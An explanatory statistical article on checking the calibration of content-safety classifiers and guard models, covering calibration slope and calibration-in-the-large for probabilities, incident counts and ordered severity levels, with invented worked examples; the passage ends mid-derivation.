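# Calibration slope and calibration-in-the-large for safety classifiers that predict severity or incident counts

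## What safety classifiers predict and how calibration is checked for yes-or-no outcomes

A safety classifier scores text, images, conversations or user accounts for harmful content or misuse. Platforms use these models to remove posts and to decide which accounts a human reviewer sees first, and chatbot developers use them to screen inputs and outputs. A safety classifier built on a language model is called a guard model. Calibration is the agreement between a model's predictions and the average outcome among the cases that received those predictions. For example, if a medical model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of death will die. Medical statisticians summarise calibration with two numbers. Calibration-in-the-large shows whether the average prediction is right, and the calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly.

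A safety classifier might predict that 1,000 accounts will commit a total of 300 violations next month, or that a message has an expected severity of 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Counting the violations after a month would check the first prediction's total, but even a count of exactly 300 would not show whether the model predicted them for the right accounts. A single grade cannot check the second prediction, because reviewers grade in whole numbers. Both checks require comparing many predictions with many outcomes and stating clearly which outcome each number refers to.

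### Four kinds of output

The simplest output to check is the probability that a message breaks the policy. The outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, according to a reference label, which the checker treats as the truth. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition of calibration using weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

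Guard models need an extra step to produce such a number, because they generate a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". They do not directly output a probability for each class, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, use a common workaround. They take the raw scores z that the model computes for the two answer words and convert them:

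p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee that events given a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time. This probability therefore needs checking like any other.

A severity level places content on an ordered scale. Microsoft grades hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6 in its *Public Preview* announcement for Azure AI Content Safety. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on levels from 0 (safe) to 4. If a classifier gives a probability for every level, the expected severity is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10 for levels 0 to 4 give an expected severity of 2.4.

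A high predicted probability of harm does not imply high severity. Yin and colleagues took unsafe responses and found that the predicted probability of "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity. For two of the three guard models they examined, the average probability stayed above 0.9 at every severity level. Yin and colleagues call this over-confidence, but it isn't necessarily, because all of the responses were violations and even a mild violation can warrant a high probability of "unsafe".

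An expected count is the average number of incidents over some period. An average of 0.3 violations per account across 1,000 accounts gives the 300 in the example above. Unlike a probability, an expected count can exceed 1, since a busy spam account may commit 25 violations in a month. Small expected counts are easy to confuse with probabilities. If 0.3 were each account's probability of committing at least one violation, the expected total would be more than 300 if some accounts could commit more than one.

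That leaves scores with no stated unit. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers shows a frame from a war film with a violence score of about 0.86, and describes such scores as the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the content belongs in the category. An earlier wording, preserved in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, added that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This area depends only on how the scores rank content, so squaring every score would not change it.

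A score of this kind, such as 0.86, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated until someone maps it to an outcome. Calibration compares a prediction with an average outcome in the same unit, and the score has no unit, so no observation could contradict it. The mapping is usually made by collecting reference labels for a sample of cases and fitting a curve from score to violation rate, average severity or incident count. Reading 0.86 as a probability is also a mapping, but often a poor one. The calibration check applies to the score and the mapping together, and it has to be repeated when the score changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

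A paper on moderation can call scores "calibrated" without showing that they match observed rates of harm. Ding and colleagues use the word for a risk score from 0 to 100. A language model assigned the training scores using a rubric with five severity tiers of 20 points each, and the researchers then rescaled those scores to agree with the safe or unsafe labels already in the data. This makes the scores consistent with the labels, but it doesn't show how often messages with a score of 70 turn out to be harmful.

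### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks worse cases above milder ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the C-statistic. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) define it in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* as the probability that a case with the event has a higher predicted risk than a case without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

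Suppose 20 of 100 messages break the policy, and a classifier gives each of those 20 a violation probability of 0.40 and each of the 80 harmless messages a probability of 0.30. The C-statistic is 1 because every violation ranks above every harmless message, so a platform that only wants to block violations can do so without error by setting its threshold at 0.35. But every probability is wrong, since the violation rate is 100% among the messages at 0.40 and zero among those at 0.30. If the platform adds up the probabilities to plan its reviewers' hours, it will expect 32 violations instead of 20.

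The C-statistic cannot detect this because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Squaring the probabilities turns 0.40 into 0.16 and 0.30 into 0.09, which lowers the expected total from 32 to about 10 but leaves the C-statistic at 1.

A classifier can also be calibrated without discriminating. Dawid mentions a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Similarly, a classifier that gives all 100 messages a probability of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated here, but its C-statistic is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which message to remove.

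### The recalibration regression

The standard check grew out of a proposal for correcting bad forecasts. According to Dawid, the statistician David Cox suggested in 1958 that people transform a poorly calibrated forecaster's probabilities before using them. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the listener should read 30% as 20%. A regression can estimate this transformation, which then shows what was wrong with the forecasts. De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, credits the logistic version of this method to Cox and to Miller and colleagues (1993).

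The method starts with a validation set of labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier. Each case has a predicted probability p̂ and an outcome y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

The analyst first converts every prediction to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.9 becomes 2.20, 0.1 becomes −2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. A straight line has no upper or lower limit, so analysts fit it on the logit scale, where every value is possible, rather than to probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this kind of transformation a link function, and the usual one for counts is the logarithm. A prediction of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so if a guard model's probabilities have been rounded to 1.000, the analyst has to recover the unrounded values or cap them.

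The next step is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the converted predictions:

logit P(y = 1) = α + ζ · logit(p̂)

Here ζ is the calibration slope and α is the free intercept, so called because the regression estimates it together with the slope. With α = 0 and ζ = 1 the equation returns p̂ unchanged, and the predictions need no correction. Undoing the logarithm makes the slope easier to read:

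actual odds = e^α × (predicted odds)^ζ

The slope ζ is a power applied to the predicted odds. When α = 0 and ζ = 0.5, a prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9, and the square root of 9 is 3, which corresponds to an actual rate of 0.75. A prediction of 0.1 corresponds to an actual rate of 0.25. So a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. With ζ = 2, a prediction of 0.6 corresponds to an actual rate of about 0.69, so the predictions are not extreme enough. De Cock Campo interprets a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its training data, and a slope above 1 as a sign of underfitting. The arithmetic shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, but attributing this to overfitting or underfitting needs more argument.

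A slope estimate also requires some overlap between the predictions for the two outcomes. In the example with perfect ranking, all violations were scored 0.40 and all harmless messages 0.30, so the fit keeps improving as ζ grows and the slope has no finite estimate.

The last step is to fit the model again with the slope held at 1:

logit P(y = 1) = α_c + logit(p̂)

Logit(p̂) is now an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Only α_c is estimated, and it is the calibration-in-the-large. It measures the average error because the best-fitting intercept in a logistic regression makes the fitted probabilities add up to the observed number of events. If the original predictions already add up to that number, α_c is 0. A negative α_c means that the predictions are too high on average, and a positive one means that they are too low.

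The two intercepts are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be serious. Here is an invented validation set of 1,000 messages for a classifier that gives each message one of two probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Messages | Expected violations | Observed violations | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 36 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 32 | 0.32 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 68 | 0.068 |

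The expected and observed totals match, so α_c is exactly 0. The slope is 0.62 because the low predictions are too low and the high ones too high. The free intercept, α, is −0.75. Reading it as calibration-in-the-large would wrongly suggest that the classifier predicts far too many violations, even though the totals match. α is the fitted log-odds of a violation at a prediction of 0.5, and in this example it reflects only the 100 messages in the second row. Many safety classifiers give hardly any predictions near 0.5, so their α is an extrapolation.

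Real models can also be accurate on average while the spread of their predictions is wrong, or the reverse. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, took a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients, and tested it on 38,642 others. Its C-statistic of 0.81, O/E ratio (observed deaths divided by expected deaths) of 1.01 and α_c of 0.019 look excellent. But its slope was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.75), because it overestimated the risk of patients to whom it gave more than about a 20% chance of dying. Their second model, for recurrence of breast cancer within five years, had the opposite fault. Its slope of 1.10 was statistically compatible with 1, but observed recurrences exceeded expected ones by 27%.

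Even in ideal conditions, a model rarely has a calibration intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. In an artificial example from the documentation of CalibrationCurves, an R package, the training and test data come from the same process, but the intercept is 0.22, so the actual odds are about 25% higher than predicted. The slope is 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.98, which narrowly excludes 1.

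### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually report a different figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen label, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × | accuracy − confidence |

Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can manipulate a grouped comparison by changing the number of groups. When they divided the heart-attack predictions into ten equal groups, nine fell below a risk of 0.2, and averaging within the tenth obscured the worst errors.

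The absolute value in ECE is a bigger problem for predicting totals, because it discards the direction of the error. Suppose two classifiers each give 1,000 messages a violation probability of 0.30, and 200 messages in the first set and 400 in the second turn out to be violations. Both classifiers have an ECE of 0.10, but calibration-in-the-large is −0.54 for the first and +0.44 for the second. A platform that hired reviewers based on these predictions would have planned for 100 too many violations in the first case and 100 too few in the second.

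## Extending slope and intercept to counts

Logistic regression accepts only outcomes of 0 and 1, so it cannot check a prediction that an account will commit three violations next month. In 2023 De Cock Campo proposed keeping the recalibration regression and replacing the logit with a link function that suits the outcome. The proposal covers any outcome whose distribution belongs to the exponential family. This family includes the yes-or-no case, the normal distribution and the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady rate. Its members share one formula for the probability (or probability density) of an outcome y:

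f(y) = exp( w · (y·θ − b(θ)) / φ + c(y, φ, w) )

Here θ determines the mean, the dispersion φ scales the variance, and w is a weight. The functions b and c depend on the distribution. A Poisson count with mean μ equals y with probability exp(y·ln μ − μ − ln y!), which fits the formula with θ = ln μ, b(θ) = e^θ and φ = w = 1. Because φ must be 1, the variance of a Poisson count always equals its mean.

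The general recalibration regression and its version with the slope held at 1 are:

g(E[y | μ̂]) = α + ζ · g(μ̂)

g(E[y | μ̂]) = α_c + g(μ̂)

Here μ̂ is the mean outcome the model predicts, E[y | μ̂] is the average outcome among cases with that prediction, and g is the link function. Setting g = logit gives the regressions for yes-or-no outcomes, and for counts g is usually the logarithm. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works for any kind of model. De Cock Campo tried it on simulated counts with regression models and boosted decision trees.

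### Calibration-in-the-large as a ratio of totals

With a log link, adding α_c to the logarithm of every prediction multiplies every prediction by e^(α_c). The best value is the one that makes the observed counts most probable. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the logarithm of their joint probability is:

ℓ(α_c) = Σ [ y·(α_c + ln μ̂) − e^(α_c)·μ̂ − ln y! ]

The derivative with respect to α_c is Σy − e^(α_c)·Σμ̂. Setting it to zero gives e^(α_c) = Σy / Σμ̂, the observed total divided by the expected total, and therefore:

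α_c = ln(O/E)

For counts, calibration-in-the-large is the natural log of the O/E ratio. An α_c of −0.22 means that 20% fewer incidents occurred than the model predicted. When a model predicts probabilities instead, α_c and ln(O/E) always have the same sign but usually differ in size.

This check needs new data because a Poisson regression with an intercept always reproduces the average count in its training data, as *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) shows for insurance losses. Its α_c on that data is therefore 0, however bad the model is. Boosted trees have no such guarantee, according to *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024), so they can get the total wrong even on their training data. For models with a log link, *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (2022) corrects the total by adding log(observed total / predicted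 total) to the intercept. This multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so it doesn't change the slope.

### The slope as a power

Undoing the logarithms in the regression with a free slope gives a power law:

average incidents = e^α × μ̂^ζ

If ζ = 0.75, an account predicted to have ten times as many incidents as another will have only about 5.6 times as many on average. As with probabilities, a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, but here the spread is measured in ratios between counts rather than odds.

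In this invented example, a model sorts 1,000 accounts into three groups and predicts how many incidents each account will cause in a month. The table gives two possible outcomes, A and B.

| Accounts | Predicted per account | Expected total | Observed total, A | Average per account, A | Observed total, B | Average per account, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1/16 | 50 | 100 | 0.125 | 154 | 0.19 |
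| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | 1 | 231 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 16 | 800 | 400 | 8 | 615 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | | 1,000 | 650 | | 1,000 | |

In outcome A, the highest prediction is 256 times the lowest, but the highest observed average is only 64 times the lowest. Since 64 is 256 to the power 0.75, the slope is 0.75. The free intercept α is 0, because ln μ̂ is 0 when μ̂ is 1, and the accounts with a prediction of 1 caused one incident each on average. The model still predicted too many incidents in total, 1,000 when 650 occurred, so O/E is 0.65 and α_c is −0.43.

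In outcome B, O/E is 1 and α_c is 0, but the slope is still 0.75 and the model is wrong about every group. The 800 low-risk accounts cause 154 incidents, three times the 50 predicted, and the 50 high-risk accounts cause 23% fewer than predicted. A platform that uses the predicted total to staff a single review team will have the right number of reviewers. If it uses the predictions to staff a separate queue for low-risk accounts, that queue will have too few.

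The point where predictions switch from too low to too high is also easy to find. At that point the prediction equals the actual average, so μ̂ = e^α × μ̂^ζ, which gives:

μ̂ = exp( α / (1 − ζ) )

The crossing point is 1 for outcome A and about 5.6 for outcome B, where α is 0.43. De Cock Campo says that a slope below 1 means low predictions are too low and high predictions are too high, but this is only true if the crossing point lies within the range of the predictions. With ζ = 0.75 and α = −1, the crossing point is 0.018 incidents, so the model would overestimate all three groups in the example. Readers therefore need α or α_c as well as the slope to tell which accounts the model underestimates.

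### Drawing the curve without a power law

Real errors need not follow a power law. A model's predictions might be accurate up to five incidents and far too high above that, but the regression would summarize both ranges with a single slope. De Cock Campo's alternative is a smoothed calibration curve drawn with loess, a method that fits a separate small regression around each prediction, using cases with similar predictions. Loess can behave erratically where there are few cases, and De Cock Campo suspects that it suits highly skewed outcomes less well. Incident counts are often highly skewed, because most accounts cause none and a few cause many. The curve is then least reliable for those few accounts, which may cause most of the incidents.

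*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) uses isotonic regression instead, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the prediction rises. Where accounts with a higher prediction have a lower average outcome than their neighbours, the method merges the two groups. The data therefore determine the bins, and the analyst doesn't have to choose how many to use.

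A curve also needs a measure of uncertainty. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, construct a band that contains all the true means at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They assume that the cases are correctly ordered from the lowest true mean to the highest. Under that assumption, pooling any run of neighbouring cases gives an upper limit for the lowest mean in the run and a lower limit for the highest. The band combines the tightest of these limits.

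Each extra run makes every limit less strict, because the chances of error add up. Three distinct predictions give only six possible runs, and in outcome A the band is roughly 0.09 to 0.16 incidents for the low-risk accounts and 7.0 to 9.1 for the high-risk ones. The predictions of 0.0625 and 16 lie well outside the band. With 1,000 distinct predictions, there are 500,500 runs, and each limit would have to hold with an error probability of about one in 20 million.

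### Earlier regressions of outcomes on forecasts

Economists had been running a version of this regression for more than fifty years before De Cock Campo generalized the framework. De Cock Campo's claim to know of no earlier extension beyond yes-or-no outcomes and their close relatives therefore needs qualification. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, regressed actual values on forecasts by ordinary least squares. In the generalized framework, this corresponds to a normal distribution and an identity link, which leaves the predictions unchanged. They called a forecast unbiased if its average equalled the average outcome and efficient if the slope was 1, and they tested both together by checking whether the intercept was 0 and the slope 1.

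With an identity link and the slope held at 1, least squares sets α_c to the average outcome minus the average prediction, which Mincer and Zarnowitz called bias. Their data show why the free intercept cannot replace it. One forecaster's predictions of US gross national product for 1953–63 averaged $459.9 billion, while the actual values averaged $458.1 billion, so the forecasts were $1.8 billion too high on average. When the slope was also fitted, it was 0.925 and the free intercept was +$32.5 billion. That intercept is the fitted output for a year with a forecast of zero, far from anything the forecaster predicted, but it could be mistaken for a large average error in the opposite direction.

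The Poisson version also existed before 2023. *Assessing calibration of prognostic risk scores* (Crowson, Atkinson and Therneau, 2016) showed that Poisson regression can check the calibration of survival models, which predict when an event such as death will occur. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2020) gives the power law explicitly, with the average outcome equal to θ·E^γ, where E is the expected risk. It also states that with γ fixed at 1, the estimate of θ is observed cases divided by expected cases, and calls this "calibration-in-the-large".

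The breast cancer outcomes are arguably not true counts, since each woman either develops the disease or doesn't, and the Poisson distribution is only an approximation that works when the disease is rare. Road engineers have used the same approach on actual counts. According to the National Academies' *Calibration and Development of State-DOT-Specific Safety Performance Functions* (2024), Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2016 to correct a predicted crash count N with the function a × N^b.

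The definition of calibration for counts was not new either. Gneiting and Resin's theory includes it as the case where the forecast is a mean, and *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) applied it to simulated Poisson counts under the name autocalibration. De Cock Campo's narrower contribution was to put the whole exponential family into one pair of equations, using names medical statisticians already used, and to supply software. This made existing ideas easier to use more than it added new ones, so anyone checking incident counts can also draw on older work in economics, insurance and road safety.

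### The choice of link

With either Mincer and Zarnowitz's identity link or the log link, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 return the original prediction, so these values indicate perfect calibration. When a model is miscalibrated, the intercept and slope describe the miscalibration differently under each link.

Suppose every prediction is too high by the same proportion, so that each account causes 65% of the incidents predicted. With a log link, the slope is 1 and α_c is −0.43, so the predictions have the right spread but are too high overall. With an identity link, the slope is 0.65 and the free intercept is 0, so the predictions look too spread out. Both descriptions are correct, because the log link measures spread by ratios and the identity link by differences, and a uniform proportional error changes only the differences.

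For outcome A in the account example, least squares with an identity link gives a slope of 0.49 and an intercept of 0.16, compared with 0.75 and 0 for the log link. The straight line fits the 50 busiest accounts well, because squared errors give large counts the most influence, but it predicts 0.65 incidents for the middle group, which averaged 1. Correcting only the level works even worse, because the average outcome is 0.35 below the average prediction, and subtracting that difference from every prediction leaves 800 accounts with an expected −0.29 incidents each.

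These are good reasons to use the log link for counts, especially when predictions vary by a factor of 100 or more. An identity link is still useful for measuring how many incidents per account the forecast is off by. CalibrationCurves' *Calibration performance using the generalized calibration framework* describes a function that lets the user choose both the distribution and the link, so a slope of 0.75 means little unless the analyst also reports the link.

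### Exposure time

An account active for two months has had twice as long to cause incidents as one active for one month. Statisticians call this time at risk the *exposure*. Insurers use the fraction of a year that a policy was in force, and a platform could use days active or messages sent. In a Poisson model such as the one in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), the expected count is a rate multiplied by the exposure, so doubling a policy's exposure doubles its expected claims.

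The simplest way to include exposure in the calibration check is to multiply the predicted rate λ̂ by the exposure v and to treat the product as μ̂. This is fine for α_c. But when the slope is free, the power applies to the exposure as well, and with ζ = 0.75 the regression assumes that doubling an account's active time raises its incidents by only 68%. If the analyst wants to know whether the predicted rates are too spread out, exposure should keep a coefficient of 1:

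ln E[y] = α + ln v + ζ · ln λ̂

The CalibrationCurves function has no separate argument for exposure, so the analyst may have to fit the regression for this version by hand. Changing the unit of time from days to months also changes α here, but not ζ.

Mistakes in counting exposure can distort the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio more than faults in the model do. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* reports on 132,139 women in Washington State, many of whom left the study early. When the researchers added up each woman's expected risk only for the time she was under observation, the model predicted 2,757 cancers and 2,699 occurred, an O/E ratio of 0.98. They then tried a method used in other studies, which keeps every woman diagnosed within five years but drops healthy women who left before then, along with their expected risk. This gave 1,157 observed cancers and 877 expected,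 an O/E ratio of 1.32 for the same model and cohort.

Moderation causes the same problem, because platforms close the accounts of people who break the rules. If a model predicts three incidents in 30 days and the platform closes the account after ten days, the expected count falls to one, assuming a steady rate. Comparing the observed count with three would make the model appear to overpredict for the accounts it rated as highest risk.

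### Predictions of zero

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so a prediction of exactly zero incidents cannot be used in a regression with a log link. Under a Poisson model, such a prediction also means that no incidents are possible, so a single incident refutes it. For yes-or-no outcomes, CalibrationCurves deletes predictions of 0 or 1 by default, on the grounds that they usually indicate a fault in the model. If the user chooses to keep them, the package replaces 0 with 0.00000001.

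Deleting predictions of 0 and replacing them with a small positive number both cause problems for counts. Suppose outcome A had included another 200 accounts with a prediction of 0 that together caused ten incidents. Deleting these accounts leaves the slope at 0.75 and removes the model's most confident mistakes from the check. Replacing 0 with 0.001 gives a slope of 0.73, and replacing it with 0.00000001 gives 0.68. The replacement value is arbitrary, but it affects the slope because the logarithm turns tiny differences near zero into large ones.

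The O/E ratio can include predictions of zero because it only uses totals, and here it is 0.66. A sensible report would give that ratio for all accounts, state how many accounts had a prediction of zero and how many incidents they caused, and estimate the slope from the remaining accounts.

### Overdispersion and excess zeros

Incidents tend to come in clusters. A spammer who posts one forbidden link may post it 25 times, but under a Poisson distribution those 25 posts would be independent events. Counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution allows are called overdispersed.

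This mainly affects the uncertainty of the estimates. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard error of α_c is 1/√O, where O is the observed total. For the 650 incidents in outcome A that is 0.039, which gives a 95% confidence interval for O/E of 0.60 to 0.70. If the variance of the counts is four times their mean, all standard errors double. The interval for O/E becomes 0.56 to 0.76, and the interval for the slope widens from 0.71–0.79 to 0.68–0.82. The conclusions do not change here, but a smaller error could appear significant only because the analyst ignored the clustering. Delong and colleagues also stress that their tests need a suitable estimate of the dispersion. To estimate it, analysts commonly divide the squared difference between each count and its fitted mean by that mean, then average the results with a small correction for the number of coefficients.

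The obvious alternative is a distribution that allows for overdispersion, usually the negative binomial, whose variance is μ + μ²/k for some positive k. This changes more than the standard errors. The correction factor c = e^(α_c) no longer equals O/E and has no simple formula. It has to satisfy an equation that Rajabi and colleagues used for road crashes in 2018, as the National Academies report:

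n = Σ (y + k) / (c·μ̂ + k)

where n is the number of cases. With k = 1, outcome A gives c = 1.17 and α_c = +0.16. The result suggests raising every prediction by 17%, although the model predicted 1,000 incidents and only 650 occurred. The reason is that a negative binomial regression expects busy accounts to be erratic and gives each of their incidents less weight. The 800 quiet accounts, whose incidents the model underestimated, then dominate the result.

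Rajabi and colleagues still recommended this factor, partly because engineers also fit the original crash models by maximum likelihood. If the predictions are wrong only by a constant factor, the Poisson and negative binomial methods estimate the same number, and the negative binomial estimate can be more precise. But when the slope is not 1, the methods estimate different quantities, and a platform checking whether it predicted the right total should keep the Poisson estimate and widen its standard error.

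Many platforms will also see more zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts, because some accounts are dormant and cannot cause incidents, and others cause incidents that nobody reports. The calibration check still works with dormant accounts. If 90% of the accounts in a group are dormant and the rest average three incidents, the group's average is 0.3, and a prediction of 0.3 for each account is calibrated. The Poisson equations compare counts only with their means, so they can estimate that average correctly even though the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution.

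A zero-inflated model, which handles excess zeros explicitly, estimates both the probability that an account is active and the average count if it is. The prediction to check is the product of the two, which is 0.3 if the probability is 0.1 and the average count is 3. An analyst who used the 3 by mistake would find an O/E ratio of 0.1 even if the observed average were exactly 0.3.

### The mean and the rest of the distribution

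For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean determines the whole distribution. If 30% of messages break the policy, the other 70% don't. But a count with a mean of 0.3 can be distributed in many ways. Suppose a model predicts 0.3 incidents for each of 1,000 accounts. The prediction is equally calibrated whether 300 accounts cause one incident each or 12 accounts cause 25 each and the other 988 cause none. Under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, about 259 accounts would cause at least one incident. The number of accounts a platform would need to investigate is very different in these three cases, but no calibration slope or intercept could distinguish them.

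Gneiting and Resin's strictest standard, auto-calibration, requires that among all cases given the same predicted distribution, outcomes behave like random draws from that distribution. Any model that meets this standard also has calibrated means, but the converse is false.

A common check on the full distribution is the probability integral transform, which places each account's outcome within its predicted distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.3 gives zero incidents a probability of 0.741, so an account with no incidents receives a random value between 0 and 0.741. An account with one incident receives a random value between 0.741 and 0.963. If the predicted distributions are right, the values spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the example with 12 prolific accounts, 988 of the 1,000 values would fall below 0.741 instead of the expected 741, which clearly shows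 the error. The check can still miss faults. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast with only three possible outcomes that passes the check but is not auto-calibrated.

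## Extending slope and intercept to ordered severity levels

Severity levels are ordinal data, which notstatschat's *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines as values with a linear ordering "but nothing more". Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 0 to 1 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Incident counts do allow these comparisons, since an account with four incidents has caused twice as many as an account with two.

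A log link is a poor choice for severity because it compares ratios, which depend on how the levels are numbered. If a platform renumbered its levels from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the slope would change even though every message kept the same severity. The order of the levels is enough to turn severity into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this message at level 3?" or "Is it at level 3 or worse?" The logistic recalibration regression can check the predicted probability for each question.

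### One regression per level or per threshold

Let p̂_k be the predicted probability of level k, and let q̂_k be the predicted probability of level k or worse. The earlier message with an expected severity of 2.4 had probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10 for levels 0 to 4, so q̂_1 is 0.95, q̂_2 is 0.85, q̂_3 is 0.50 and q̂_4 is 0.10.

Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, compared three ways of estimating calibration slopes and intercepts for outcomes like these, such as grades of coronary artery disease. Two of them are ordinary logistic regressions. The per-level version asks whether each level occurs as often as predicted:

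logit P(y = k) = α_k + ζ_k · logit(p̂_k)

The per-threshold version does the same for "level k or worse":

logit P(y ≥ k) = α_k + ζ_k · logit(q̂_k)

As before, fixing ζ_k at 1 gives α_c. Five levels need five per-level regressions but only four per-threshold ones, because every message is at level 0 or worse.

The per-threshold version takes the order of the levels into account, while the per-level version would give the same results if the levels were shuffled. Suppose a classifier puts ten percentage points of probability on level 4 that belong on level 3. Its predictions for levels 3 and 4 are wrong, but the only threshold affected is level 4. If the ten points belong on level 0 instead, its predictions are still wrong for only two levels, but they are wrong for all four thresholds.

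If calibration-in-the-large is perfect at every threshold, it is also perfect at every level, and vice versa. Each α_c is 0 exactly when the average predicted probability equals the observed rate. Threshold rates are sums of level rates, and level rates are differences between neighbouring threshold rates, so if one set of predicted rates matches the observed rates, the other must too. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give this equivalence for predicted distributions in general and call the property marginal calibration.

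Slopes have no such equivalence. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast for three ordered levels that is right at every threshold. Scaled to 1,000 messages, it looks like this:

| Messages | Predicted probabilities of levels 0, 1 and 2 | Observed at level 0 | Observed at level 1 | Observed at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
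| 200 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The predicted probability of level 1 or worse is 0.50 for the first 600 messages and 0.75 for the other 400, and 300 messages in each set reach that level, as predicted. The predictions for level 2 are also right, since 200 of the 800 messages with a predicted probability of 0.25 reach it, as do 100 of the 200 with a predicted probability of 0.50. Both thresholds have a slope of 1 and an α_c of 0.

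The per-level check gives a very different result for level 1. Of the 800 messages given a 25% chance of being at level 1, 32.5% were at that level, compared with 20% of the 200 messages given a 50% chance. The predicted and actual totals are both 300 messages, but the slope is −0.60. A platform that used these probabilities to decide who gets a level 1 warning would do better if it reversed their ranking.

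The same distinction matters for graphs. A bar chart of predicted and observed level frequencies compares only overall rates, which even very simple models usually match. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) shows two models whose bar charts reveal no problem, although separate calibration plots for each threshold show that one model's probabilities are not extreme enough.

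### Recalibration in the model's own form

A logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on the data used to fit it. Edlinger and colleagues note that models for ordered levels don't have this property under the per-level and per-threshold checks. Their third approach restores it by giving the recalibration regression the same form as the prediction model, so each type of model needs its own recalibration regression.

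The most general type they studied is multinomial logistic regression, which ignores the order of the levels and compares each one with a reference level, here level 0. It predicts the log-ratios L_k = ln(p_k / p_0). Any classifier that gives every level a nonzero probability also implies these log-ratios. For a guard model that converts raw scores for five answer words into probabilities, L_k is the score for level k minus the score for level 0.

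van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing calibration of multinomial risk prediction models*, proposed regressing the outcome on all of these log-ratios at once:

ln( P(y = k) / P(y = 0) ) = α_k + Σ_j β_kj · L̂_j

Five levels require four such equations, each with an intercept and four coefficients, for a total of 20 numbers to estimate. If the predictions are right, every α_k is 0, every β_kk is 1, and the other coefficients, which connect one level's equation to another level's log-ratio, are 0.

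Those other coefficients look dispensable, but Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, warn that without them the result depends on the choice of reference level. To see why, suppose each level has only its own slope, β_1 for level 1 and β_2 for level 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second compares level 2 with level 1:

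ln( P(y = 2) / P(y = 1) ) = (α_2 − α_1) + β_2 · ln(p̂_2 / p̂_1) + (β_2 − β_1) · ln(p̂_1 / p̂_0)

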